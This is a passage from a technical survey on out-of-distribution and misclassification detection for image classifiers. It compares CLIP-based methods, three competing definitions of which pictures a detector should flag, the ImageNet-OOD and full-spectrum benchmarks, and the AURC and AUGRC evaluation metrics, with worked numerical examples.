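Vision-language models such as CLIP change what it means for a class to be new. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe how it can classify without any training on the task:

1. The user supplies a list of class names.
2. Each name goes into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", which the text encoder turns into a vector.
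3. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector of the same length.
4. The model calculates the cosine similarity between the picture and each phrase and multiplies it by 100 to get the logits.
5. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

If a user gives CLIP the class list "ape, bear", a meerkat is a new class, even though CLIP's training data almost certainly included meerkats. The user can make it a known class by adding its name to the list. An ordinary classifier's list is the same as its set of training classes, but CLIP's list can omit things the model recognises well and include things it barely recognises.

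The model still has to divide 100% probability among the class names it receives. If the meerkat picture has a similarity of 0.20 to "a photo of an ape" and 0.19 to "a photo of a bear", the logits are 20 and 19, and ape gets 73%. Some methods therefore add names that are not on the user's list. If they added "meerkat" and its similarity were 0.27, the probability of ape would fall below 0.1% and the system could reject the picture.

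Of course, this requires the right extra names. Researchers have obtained strong results by supplying the actual names of the unseen test classes, which gives the model information that it would not have in use. A method called NegLabel instead takes words from WordNet, a database of English words, that are least similar to the listed names. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared it with MCM, which uses only the listed names and takes the top softmax probability at a lower temperature multiplier. For CLIP's ViT-B/16 version, the AUROCs were:

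| Known classes | MCM, near | MCM, far | NegLabel, near | NegLabel, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 84.6% | 96.9% | 86.1% | 98.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 68.9% | 91.3% | 73.2% | 94.7% |
| Satellite images | 71.9% | 86.8% | 65.9% | 98.5% |
| Textures | 61.8% | 86.9% | 55.0% | 90.7% |

The two ImageNet rows use the same outlier pictures, so the difference of nearly 16 points in MCM's near results comes from the known classes. With 1,000 known classes, an object from a new class is more likely to resemble one of them.

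NegLabel always helped on far classes, but it hurt on near classes for satellite images and textures. A plausible reason is that words chosen to be unlike the listed names rarely describe a similar texture or type of land. CLIP is also generally weaker on such images. It correctly classified only 70% of the known satellite images, compared with 99.8% for a fine-tuned ResNet-18.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' method, COOkeD, averages the class probabilities from CLIP, an ordinary classifier trained on the task, and a single linear layer trained on CLIP's image features. Its confidence score is based on the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. If CLIP and the trained classifier predict different classes, the average is spread out even when each model is confident.

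On ImageNet, the version with the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 compares with other recent methods as follows:

| Method | Model | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| SCALE | ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| NegLabel | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 77.9% | 94.8% |
| COOkeD | ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 95.2% |

One entry on the public leaderboard, CombOOD, has a much higher near result of 95.2%. Unusually, its far result is lower, at 90.2%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues could not include it in their wider tests because of implementation problems, so its results need independent confirmation. Excluding CombOOD, the best methods in this comparison still rank a picture from a near new class above a familiar picture almost one time in five.

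COOkeD's main advantage is that it avoids the worst failures of the classifiers it combines. With the smaller CLIP and a ResNet-50, it detected near new classes of textures with an AUROC of 79.4%, against 61.8% for MCM. It is not always better than a single classifier. In a test on satellite images, a ResNet-18 alone detected near new classes with an AUROC of 94.9%, slightly above the 94.3% of the ensemble that included it.

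## Where the boundaries between the three kinds are disputed

To test a detector, researchers must first decide which pictures it ought to flag. They agree about a meerkat shown to a classifier of apes and bears, since neither available answer is right. They disagree about a blurred ape that the classifier names correctly, and about an ordinary ape that it calls a bear. Published evaluations follow one of these rules:

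- Under the **any-shift rule**, a detector should flag every picture that departs from the training distribution, whether the class or only the appearance has changed.
- Under the **new-class rule**, it should flag pictures from new classes and treat shifted pictures of known classes as normal.
- Under the **failure rule**, it should flag every picture that this particular classifier gets wrong.

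The earlier batch of 10,000 pictures shows how far apart the rules are. It had 8,000 familiar pictures with 400 errors, 1,500 shifted pictures with 450 errors, and 500 pictures from new classes, all of them errors. A detector that followed its rule perfectly would do this:

| Rule | Pictures flagged | Correct answers among them | Errors left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-shift | 2,000 | 1,050 | 400 |
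| New-class | 500 | 0 | 850 |
| Failure | 1,350 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the answers withheld under the any-shift rule would have been right. Under the new-class rule, 850 of the 9,500 accepted answers (8.9%) would be wrong. The failure rule would accept no wrong answers, though no real detector could follow it perfectly. If developers made the network more robust, the failure rule would flag fewer pictures, but the other two rules would flag as many as before.

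### Flagging every shifted picture

The any-shift rule comes from Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*. They point out that an ordinary classifier assumes a closed world, in which every input resembles the training data, and that it fails silently when the assumption breaks. They distinguish semantic shift, the arrival of new classes, from non-semantic shift, in which a known class takes another form, such as a cartoon or a sketch. (Jaeger and colleagues use "non-semantic" differently, for far new classes.)

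Hsu and colleagues represent both shifts with one variable, which is "in" if a picture comes from the training distribution and "out" if it does not. They argue that a model generally cannot tell the two shifts apart, and that estimating this one variable is enough to deal with both. It also gives another explanation of overconfidence:

p(class | in, picture) = p(class and in | picture) ÷ p(in | picture)

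An ordinary classifier reports the left-hand side, which assumes that the picture is "in". Suppose an unfamiliar picture has a 10% chance of being "in" and a 9% chance of being both "in" and an ape. The classifier reports 0.09 ÷ 0.10, or 90%, for ape. Hsu and colleagues therefore built a network that calculates each logit by dividing one output by another, hoping that the two would act as the formula's numerator and denominator. Either output can then serve as the confidence score. Training needs no outlier examples, but they acknowledge that the outputs are not guaranteed to learn these quantities.

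One study compared the detection of new classes and covariate shift on DomainNet, a collection of images that show the same kinds of object in several styles. It split the object classes into groups A and B and trained only on real photographs of group A. It then used photographs of group B as examples of new classes, and images of group A in other styles as examples of covariate shift. The two differed significantly in how hard they were to detect.

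Hsu and colleagues ask how a model can reject a *low-confidence* prediction on a shifted picture of a known class, which would leave confident, correct answers alone. Their test goes further and counts every shifted picture as an outlier. There is a sound reason to flag them all, because an error rate measured on ordinary photographs may not hold for sketches.

### Flagging only new classes

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the any-shift rule contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. A hospital that buys a chest X-ray classifier wants it to work on its own machines, and a detector that rejects every image from a new machine makes the classifier useless there.

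The new-class rule is also the usual definition of the field. Lu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describes the task as finding test samples outside the training categories. Most tests under that definition simply leave out shifted pictures of known classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu put them back in and count them as normal, which they call full-spectrum detection. They built three benchmarks:

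| Benchmark | Training data | Shifted, counted as normal | Near new classes | Far new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | MNIST handwritten digits | House numbers and USPS digits | Letters, clothing | Textures, objects, scenes |
| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Digits, clothing, textures, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
| COVID | Chest X-rays from one source | Chest X-rays from two other sources | Bone X-rays, CT scans | Digits, photographs, textures |

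The familiar scores did badly. These are the average AUROCs for separating normal pictures, shifted ones included, from new classes:

| Score | DIGITS, near | DIGITS, far | OBJECTS, near | OBJECTS, far | COVID, near | COVID, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 36.1% | 54.9% | 71.6% | 72.3% | 21.7% | 29.7% |
| Energy | 31.6% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 45.5% | 53.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.8% | 67.5% | 72.5% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
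| SEM | 88.5% | 69.7% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 97.2% | 81.7% |

An AUROC below 50% means the score usually ranks the new classes as more familiar than the normal pictures. For the letters in DIGITS, the top probability reached an AUROC of 88.8% when only MNIST digits counted as normal, but 32.5% when the house numbers and USPS digits did too. According to *ImageNet-OOD*, a 2023 study described below, detection was also much worse under full-spectrum conditions in the later benchmark OpenOOD v1.5.

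SEM is Yang, Zhou and Liu's own score, designed to ignore style:

SEM = log p(top-layer features) − log p(style)

The style part uses only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which reflect properties such as contrast and texture. Suppose a house number has log-probabilities of −20 for its top-layer features and −15 for its style, while a letter drawn like an MNIST digit has −12 and −2. The house number is less probable overall, but subtracting the style term gives it an SEM of −5 and the letter −10, so SEM correctly ranks the house number as more familiar. The subtraction assumes that content and style are independent, which is only roughly true of real pictures.

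SEM's advantage is small on OBJECTS, and in the COVID benchmark SEM did worse than Mahalanobis distance at separating chest X-rays from CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 52.5% against 77.1%. The shifted group in that benchmark has only 375 X-rays, all from positive cases. A more robust finding comes from the traditional digit test, which has no shifted digits. Yang, Zhou and Liu used the style part alone on this test, and it reached 99.8% on the letters and did at least as well on the other sets, so a detector could score almost perfectly there without recognising shapes.

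The weakness of the new-class rule is that a classifier can also misclassify pictures from known classes. About 78% of the normal test pictures in DIGITS are covariate-shifted, most of them house numbers, and a small network trained only on MNIST probably misreads many of them. Full-spectrum scoring penalises a detector for withholding those wrong answers.

### Flagging what the classifier gets wrong

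Jaeger and colleagues argue for the failure rule by pointing out that, in most papers on OOD detection, researchers say they want to catch a classifier's failures but then measure whether a score predicts an outlier label. Jaeger and colleagues want the score to be tested on whether it predicts the classifier's failures, and accept the outlier label only for problems that don't involve a classifier, such as anomaly detection on unlabelled data.

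Two other groups reached nearly the same position. As Baek and colleagues describe Averly and Chao's model-specific definition (2023), a detector should accept familiar and shifted pictures that the model classifies correctly, and reject misclassified ones and everything from new classes. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) say a detector should reject any prediction that does not match what a person would expect. In practice they use the dataset's labels as the human expectation, so mistakes in those labels carry over into the test.

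Zhu and colleagues argue that accepting all covariate-shifted pictures is unsafe because some lead to errors, and that rejecting all of them is wasteful because a network handles many of them reliably. They also object to the usual test on familiar pictures, which rewards a detector for accepting a wrong answer.

Accepting this second objection changes the ranking of methods. Zhu and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, on a ResNet-50. They measured the share of outliers each method accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. Maximum softmax probability was 27.5% worse than GradNorm when all of ImageNet's validation pictures counted as familiar, but 16.6% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

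The reversal happens because the threshold depends on which pictures count as familiar. If a network misclassifies 240 of 1,000 familiar pictures, a threshold that accepts 950 of them must accept at least 190 misclassified ones. Maximum softmax probability tends to give misclassified pictures low scores, so the threshold has to be much lower, and it then accepts outliers too. If only the 760 correctly classified pictures count as familiar, the threshold needs to accept just 722 of them and can stay high. Across 45 classifiers and eight test sets, Zhu and colleagues found that maximum softmax probability, the old baseline, matched or beat many newer methods, and that some methods that nearly failed on one network were the best on another.

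The failure rule also has drawbacks. If 1,000 pictures are so blurred that a classifier of apes and bears can only guess, about 500 guesses will be right. Under the rule, a detector should accept those pictures and reject the rest. Because nothing in the pictures distinguishes the right guesses from the wrong ones, a cautious engineer would reject all 1,000.

There are reasons to flag a picture besides error. A developer who wants to add new species to a classifier needs to find pictures of those species, and misclassified pictures of bears, which the classifier already covers, don't help. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, stress that the right response depends on the kind of shift, since a developer may respond to one picture by removing noise, to another by deleting it and to a third by retraining the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues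 make a related concession when they test new-class shift by itself, leaving out misclassified pictures of familiar classes because including them would make the result less clear.

The failure rule is still the best of the three for a system meant to withhold wrong answers, because it measures the harm directly. The new-class rule suits people looking for new classes. The any-shift rule makes most sense as a warning that old test results may no longer apply, which concerns a whole stream of pictures more than any one of them.

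### What detectors respond to

Full-spectrum tests suggested that detectors designed to find new classes respond mostly to changes in appearance. But most outlier sets differ from the training data in both class and appearance, which makes it hard to tell which difference affected a detector's score. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the two in *ImageNet-OOD*.

They took new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, so that both groups of pictures had been collected in the same way. They removed the 1,000 classes and all broader and narrower terms for them. They also removed all classes of living things, because the hierarchy handles informal categories badly. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not linked to the class "cattle". This left 5,074 candidates. They narrowed these to 2,874 close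 relatives of ImageNet classes, then selected 637 classes by hand, with 31,807 pictures in total.

They then tested detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the scores, including ViM, which combines features and logits. In the "sketches" columns, the known classes appear as drawings.

| Score | Sketches, new-class rule | Sketches, failure rule | Ordinary pictures, new-class rule | Ordinary pictures, failure rule |
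|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 46.4% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 41.0% | 72.6% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 39.9% | 70.9% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 31.8% | 64.7% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 30.7% | 51.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |

Every score usually ranked photographs of new classes above drawings of known classes, and the newer scores did so more often than the top probability did. On ordinary pictures, the best newer score beat the top probability by less than one point under the new-class rule. On OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from another source, ViM had led by 4.3 points. Much of that lead probably came from the change of source, since ViM tends to give low scores to texture-like pictures, which are more common in OpenImage-O.

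Maximum logit's small gain over the top probability also came only from ranking misclassified ImageNet pictures above new classes (61.8% against 54.7%). It was slightly worse at ranking correctly classified ImageNet pictures above new classes (86.3% against 86.9%). Ranking misclassified pictures above new classes counts as progress under the new-class rule but as harm under the failure rule.

Distance from the training data might explain why detectors react so strongly to drawings, so Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky controlled for it. They used a network trained on other photographs to measure each picture's distance from its nearest ImageNet neighbour. They then compared new classes with artistic renditions of known classes, such as paintings and toys, at similar distances. With energy as the detection score, the fitted AUROC at zero distance was about 85 to 87% for the renditions and 76 to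 78% for the new classes. With the top probability as the score, there was no significant difference between the two groups.

They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so can't recognize any picture as familiar. The detectors still flagged blurred pictures and accepted noisy ones, but stayed near chance on the new classes. Part of their response to appearance therefore comes from the structure of the networks rather than from training.

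A threshold that rejects 75% of the new-class pictures also discards many pictures that were classified correctly. Thresholding the top probability discards 18% of correctly classified ordinary pictures and 54% of correctly classified corrupted ones, while thresholding ViM discards 22% and 85%.

This is strong evidence against treating a high score on a mixed outlier set as skill at finding new classes. However, it covers only convolutional networks, and its outlier set has no living things, so it cannot test meerkats. It also complicates Zhu and colleagues' comparison. On one ResNet-50, GradNorm had a lower AUROC than the top probability on both ImageNet-OOD and OpenImage-O, even when misclassified pictures were counted as familiar. GradNorm's earlier lead must be partly due to the choice of outlier sets or of measure.

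### When an unseen breed is a new class

Any rule for separating the three kinds requires someone to decide which class a picture belongs to, and that depends on the classifier's list of classes. If the list contains "dog", a kuvasz is a dog of an unseen breed, and "dog" is the right answer. If the list contains "Great Pyrenees" and other breeds but no kuvasz, the same photograph shows a new class, and every answer is wrong. The training photographs could also be identical in both cases, with only the class names changed.

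Class names do not always determine whether an image belongs to a new class. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. Nothing in its training distinguishes "dog against vehicle" from "animal against vehicle", so a cat could be a new class or an unfamiliar kind of animal. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore gave each known class its broadest reading. For every pair of classes, they found the category that contains both and broadened each class to the level just below it. In the example, "dog" becomes "animal", so they exclude the cat from the outlier set.

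This precaution is sensible for a benchmark, but a user may need the narrow reading. Labelling a cat "dog" is an error for someone counting dogs but not for someone checking a road for animals. The failure rule has the same problem, because the failure label also depends on whether "dog" is an acceptable answer for a cat.

Known objects also get into outlier sets when classes overlap. ImageNet-O, for example, contains "pastry dough", which falls under ImageNet's class "dough". Another outlier set contains the class "basin", and many of the pictures in that class look just like ImageNet's "lakeside" pictures.

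### How much variation still counts as familiar

Appearance has no natural boundary either. Jaeger and colleagues say that what makes a shifted picture an outlier is highly subjective. In Baek and colleagues' rephotographed pictures, for example, no particular lighting or camera setting separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

The formal definition sets no boundary because it describes distributions, not single pictures. In the earlier wildlife example, 5% of summer pictures and 60% of winter pictures showed dusk. With equal numbers of pictures from each season, a dusk picture has an 8% chance of coming from summer (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60)), and a daylight picture has a 70% chance. If summer is the training distribution, a test under the any-shift rule would label all winter pictures as outliers, including the 40% taken in daylight that look just like summer ones.

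The failure rule has an advantage here because it only requires checking whether the classifier's answer was right, not deciding how dark an image must be to count as covariate shift. The three sources of error still help explain why a classifier failed.

### Cases outside the division

**Changed class frequencies** cause errors without producing any unusual pictures. Recall the patches of dark fur behind leaves, of which 70% showed bears and 30% apes. Suppose the training data had equal numbers of the two animals, and the camera moves to a park where only 20% of the animals are bears. The chance that a patch shows a bear is now:

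(0.70 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (0.70 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 37%

The answer "bear" used to be wrong 30% of the time and is now wrong 63% of the time, but the classifier's confidence is still 70%. This is not covariate shift, because the relation between picture and label has changed, and it is not new-class shift, because no new class has appeared. A developer who knows the new frequencies can correct the probabilities with the same formula, but a score computed from the picture alone cannot detect the change.

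**Changed labelling rules** can make a label wrong without changing the pictures or how often they appear. If pathologists revise what counts as tumour tissue, a slide that was correctly labelled "normal" last year may be wrongly labelled today. A detector that follows the any-shift or new-class rule would have nothing to flag. The failure rule would count the errors once someone had relabelled the slides, although the classifier's confidence on those slides would be the same as before. Jaziri and colleagues classify both later editing of labels and changes in class frequency as label shift, which they leave out of their study because it calls for different assumptions and tools.

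**Adversarial images** contain small changes chosen to mislead a classifier. Jaziri and colleagues count them as covariate shift, since an altered ape is still an ape. This is formally correct, but it groups them with fog, which does not depend on the classifier's weights. An attacker can use the weights to find the most damaging change and can also target the confidence score. In tests with CIFAR-10 networks, Jaziri and colleagues found that several common scores placed adversarial images closer to the familiar images than they placed pictures of butterflies or handwritten digits. Under the new-class rule, accepting adversarial images is correct even when the classifier mislabels them.

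**Pictures with several objects** can belong to a known class and a new one at the same time. ImageNet has a class for scuba divers but none for the aqualung, the breathing apparatus they wear. Nearly every ImageNet-21K picture labelled "aqualung" shows a diver wearing one, so a classifier that answers "scuba diver" can correctly name something in the picture and still disagree with the label. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky excluded such classes from their benchmark, but a wildlife camera can still record scenes that mix known and new classes. Suppose an ape and a meerkat walk past together, and only the ape is a known class. The answer "ape" is right if the user wants to know which known animal is present, but wrong if the user wants to know about everything in view.

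## How error detection is measured

A system that withholds doubtful predictions has fewer silent failures if its classifier makes fewer errors or its confidence score ranks the remaining errors lower. Jaeger and colleagues wanted a measure that reflects both. The standard measures in each research field reflect only one, or add a requirement unrelated to setting a threshold.

### What the usual measures leave out

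Researchers in misclassification detection mostly use the AUROC with the failure label (AUROC_f). This metric doesn't depend on how many predictions are wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 5 errors on 100 pictures, and right predictions score higher than those errors 80% of the time. A new training method adds 10 errors, all of which score below every right prediction, and leaves the ranking of the first five unchanged. AUROC_f rises from 80% to (5 × 80% + 10 × 100%) ÷ 15 = 93%, although the classifier now makes three times as many errors.

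Many confidence-scoring methods also change the classifier, so each method has its own set of errors to detect. For example, Deep Gamblers changes the training loss, and Monte Carlo dropout averages several runs, which can change the predicted class. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC_f than dropout's averaged top probability on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its developers had reported. But the dropout classifier was more accurate, and when Jaeger and colleagues measured accuracy and error detection together, dropout did better on both datasets.

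Researchers in OOD detection compute the AUROC with labels that mark each image as an inlier or an outlier. Suppose a classifier trained on apes and bears, but not meerkats, calls an ape a bear with a confidence score of 0.9 and a meerkat an ape with a score of 0.6. With these labels, the pair counts as a success because the inlier has the higher score. But both predictions are wrong, and a threshold of 0.8 would accept the first. A better confidence score might give the misclassified ape 0.5, which would lower the AUROC.

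Researchers in uncertainty estimation often use the negative log-likelihood or the Brier score:

negative log-likelihood = average of −log(probability of the correct class)

Brier score = average over pictures of [sum over classes of (probability − target)²]

The Brier score compares the probability of each class with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the Brier score and negative log-likelihood depend on ranking and calibration together. Suppose a two-class network gives three right answers with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80, and one wrong answer with 0.60. Its negative log-likelihood is 0.31 and its Brier score is 0.21. Dividing all the logits by 2 changes the probabilities to 0.91, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.55. The answers and their order stay the same, so the system can still accept exactly the same pictures. But negative log-likelihood worsens to 0.40 and the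 Brier score to 0.24.

Both formulas also need a probability for every class, so they do not work for scores such as the Mahalanobis distance or the Deep Gamblers reserve. A comparison based on these formulas leaves out many competing methods.

### The risk-coverage curve

Jaeger and colleagues chose a measure from selective classification, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, sort the predictions from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and record the error rate among those accepted so far. Here are ten invented predictions:

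| Rank | Score | Prediction | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | wrong | 10% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 30% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.93 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.90 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.86 | right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.80 | right | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
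| 9 | 0.71 | wrong | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.58 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The AURC is the average of that column, 0.324, and lower values are better. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the AURC estimates the selective risk a user can expect if the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

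The calculation needs a rule for tied scores, which are common at values of exactly 0 or 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that one published program treated tied predictions as separate steps, so the result depended partly on the arbitrary order of the ties. In another, the risk dropped to zero after the last step, which favoured methods with many ties at the top. They rewrote the code to fix both problems. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that still uses AURC, averages over all possible orders within a tie.

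The AURC works with any confidence score, because it uses only the order of the scores. It also depends on the classifier's accuracy, even if the ranking is perfect. Rabanser and Papernot's ideal classifier has a selective risk of zero until coverage reaches its accuracy, and of (c − accuracy) ÷ c at any higher coverage c. For a large test set, averaging over all coverages gives:

best possible AURC = (1 − accuracy) + accuracy × ln(accuracy)

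This is 0.005 for a classifier with 90% accuracy and 0.050 for one with 70%, although AUROC_f is 100% for both.

An older variant, excess AURC (e-AURC), subtracts this best value to try to measure ranking alone, but the result still depends on accuracy. A score that orders predictions at random has an AURC equal to the error rate, so its e-AURC is −accuracy × ln(accuracy). That is 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.250 at 70%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. Jaeger and colleagues rejected e-AURC because, even if it did isolate the ranking, it would have the same blind spot as AUROC_f.

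### Why new-class tests leave out familiar errors

In a new-class test, the test set combines familiar pictures with pictures from unseen classes. The classifier also gets some familiar pictures wrong, and counting those errors would make it harder to see how well a score detects new classes. Jaeger and colleagues therefore remove the misclassified familiar pictures before calculating the AURC, leaving only new-class pictures and correctly classified familiar ones.

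Accuracy still affects the result. Suppose the test set has 9,000 familiar pictures and 10,000 from new classes. A classifier with 94% accuracy keeps 8,460 of the familiar pictures, so new classes make up 54% of the remaining set. A classifier with 80% accuracy keeps 7,200, so new classes make up 58%. The best possible AURC is 0.184 for the first classifier and 0.217 for the second. Jaeger and colleagues therefore use AURC here instead of AUROC_f, which would be 100% in both cases.

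The same arithmetic makes the AURC depend heavily on how many new-class pictures the researchers happened to include. Jaeger and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.35% accuracy on 9,000 familiar pictures, combined with either 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-100 or 26,032 house numbers. With the top probability as the score, the results compare with the best possible values as follows:

| New classes | Share of the remaining test set | Best possible AURC | Measured AURC |
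|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 54% | 0.183 | 0.226 |
| House numbers (far) | 75% | 0.409 | 0.429 |

The measured AURC is almost twice as high for house numbers as for CIFAR-100, mostly because of the size of the house-number collection. The result for house numbers is only 0.020 above its best possible value, compared with 0.043 for CIFAR-100, so the higher AURC does not mean that house numbers are much harder to detect.

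AURC values from new-class tests are therefore comparable only between methods tested on the same pictures. Even then, the share of new-class pictures in the test determines how much accuracy counts relative to ranking. A wildlife camera that records one unknown animal in a hundred pictures would need a different balance from a test set in which three quarters of the pictures show new classes.

### How a few confident errors can dominate

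Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, although several of them, including Jaeger, had worked on the earlier paper that recommended it. They argue that selective risk is useful at a single threshold, where a patient, for example, can use it to see how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. But averaging it over all thresholds, as AURC does, gives too much weight to the most confident errors, they say.

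The reason is that selective risk divides by the number of accepted predictions, which is small at low coverage. In the table above, the first error alone keeps the selective risk at 50% after two predictions and at 20% after five. With N predictions, an error at rank r adds this much to the AURC:

(1 ÷ N) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N]

The error at rank 1 contributes 0.293 of the total AURC of 0.324, or 90%. The errors at ranks 9 and 10 contribute 0.021 and 0.010.

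*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weight of an error for an unlimited number of predictions. An error whose score is higher than a share G of all scores has a weight of −ln(1 − G). The weight is 0.69 at the median and 4.61 at the 99th percentile, and has no upper limit. In a test set of 9,000 pictures, an error with the highest score counts about as much as 14 errors at the median score.

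As a result, AURC can improve when both accuracy and ranking get worse. Traub and colleagues show this with three invented scores that each rank 20 predictions. The effect also appears with ten. System A is the one in the table above:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong predictions | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC_f | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.256 |

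System B makes more errors and ranks them less well, but its AURC is better because none of its most confident predictions is wrong. B is the better choice for someone who plans to accept only the three most confident predictions. But as a summary over all thresholds, the AURC gives too much weight to a single prediction.

### Averaging the share of silent failures

Traub and colleagues' alternative divides the accepted errors by all predictions, including the rejected ones. They call the result generalized risk. It is the share of all cases that end as silent failures:

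generalized risk = accepted errors ÷ all predictions

For system A, the share of silent failures is 10% after each of the first eight predictions, 20% after the ninth and 30% after the tenth. The area under this curve is the **AUGRC**, the share of silent failures averaged over all coverages. It ranges from 0 to 1/2. It is 1/2 when every prediction is wrong, because the share of silent failures then equals the coverage, which averages 1/2.

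The AUGRC can be written in terms of accuracy (acc) and AUROC_f:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² ÷ 2

To see why, pick two predictions at random and use the first one's score as the threshold. The AUGRC is the probability that the second prediction is wrong and reaches that threshold. This can happen in two ways:

- **The first is right and the second is wrong.** The probability of drawing such a pair is acc × (1 − acc). The wrong prediction has the higher score with probability 1 − AUROC_f. Multiplying these gives the first term.
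- **Both are wrong.** The probability of this is (1 − acc)². Either one is equally likely to have the higher score, so the second reaches the threshold half of the time. This gives the second term.

The first term measures the effect of imperfect ranking and is zero if AUROC_f is 100%. The second term remains even with a perfect ranking, because the system has to accept some errors at high coverage.

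Two classifiers show how the terms combine:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| AUROC_f | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| First term | 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0090 | 0.15 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0071 |
| Second term | 0.10² ÷ 2 = 0.0050 | 0.05² ÷ 2 = 0.0013 |
| AUGRC | 0.0140 | 0.0084 |

Averaged over all coverages, classifier 1 has 14 silent failures per 1,000 pictures and classifier 2 has about 8. Classifier 2 ranks its errors less well but makes half as many. To match classifier 2 without becoming more accurate, classifier 1 would need an AUROC_f of about 0.96.

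Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a summary measure. It should improve whenever accuracy or AUROC_f improves and the other stays constant, depend on both accuracy and ranking, judge ranking in an understandable way, accept any confidence score, and allow definitions of error other than right or wrong. The AUGRC meets the first requirement, since it always falls when either accuracy or AUROC_f improves and the other stays constant. Some earlier measures fail it badly. For example, with a perfect ranking, F1-AUC gets worse as accuracy rises above about 56%.

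System A has an AUGRC of 0.115 and system B has 0.170, so system A, which is more accurate and has the better ranking, now comes first. An error's weight in the AUGRC is G, the share of scores below its own. An error at the 99th percentile therefore counts about twice as much as one at the median, compared with 6.6 times in the AURC.

The AUGRC still depends on the test mix. For the CIFAR-10 classifier above, the second term alone is 0.146 with CIFAR-100 as the new classes and 0.284 with house numbers. Traub and colleagues measured AUGRC values of 0.166 and 0.291 for the top probability. Nearly all of the 0.291 comes from how many house-number images are in the test set, so readers can learn little about the score from it unless they also know the accuracy or AUROC_f.

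### How much the rankings changed

To test whether the choice of measure affects real comparisons, Traub and colleagues used the datasets and most of the methods from Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark. They ranked 13 confidence-scoring methods on the ordinary test pictures of six datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. For each dataset, they drew 500 random samples of the test pictures, with replacement, and averaged each method's rank over the samples. The top three methods differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets. Pairwise significance tests suggested that both rankings were stable, so random variation in the test pictures is unlikely to explain the differences.

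Changes in rank can make small differences look large. On BREEDS, six of the 13 scores had AUGRC values between 0.00686 and 0.00698, a range of about one silent failure per 8,000 pictures. A method can move several places in the ranking within this group without any user noticing. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of measure can change which method a paper calls the best, but weaker evidence that choosing by AURC leads to a much worse system.

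The clearest case comes from CIFAR-10, where Traub and colleagues compared the Deep Gamblers reserve with a score based on the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout's averaged probabilities. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but dropout had the better AURC. Only four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve, at coverages up to about 27%. Among both systems' most confident errors, the researchers found images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

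In such cases, the AURC gives the most weight to test pictures that the classifier may have classified correctly. The AUGRC reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a mislabelled picture at the top of the confidence ranking still counts twice as much as an error at the median.

### Later practice and newer measures

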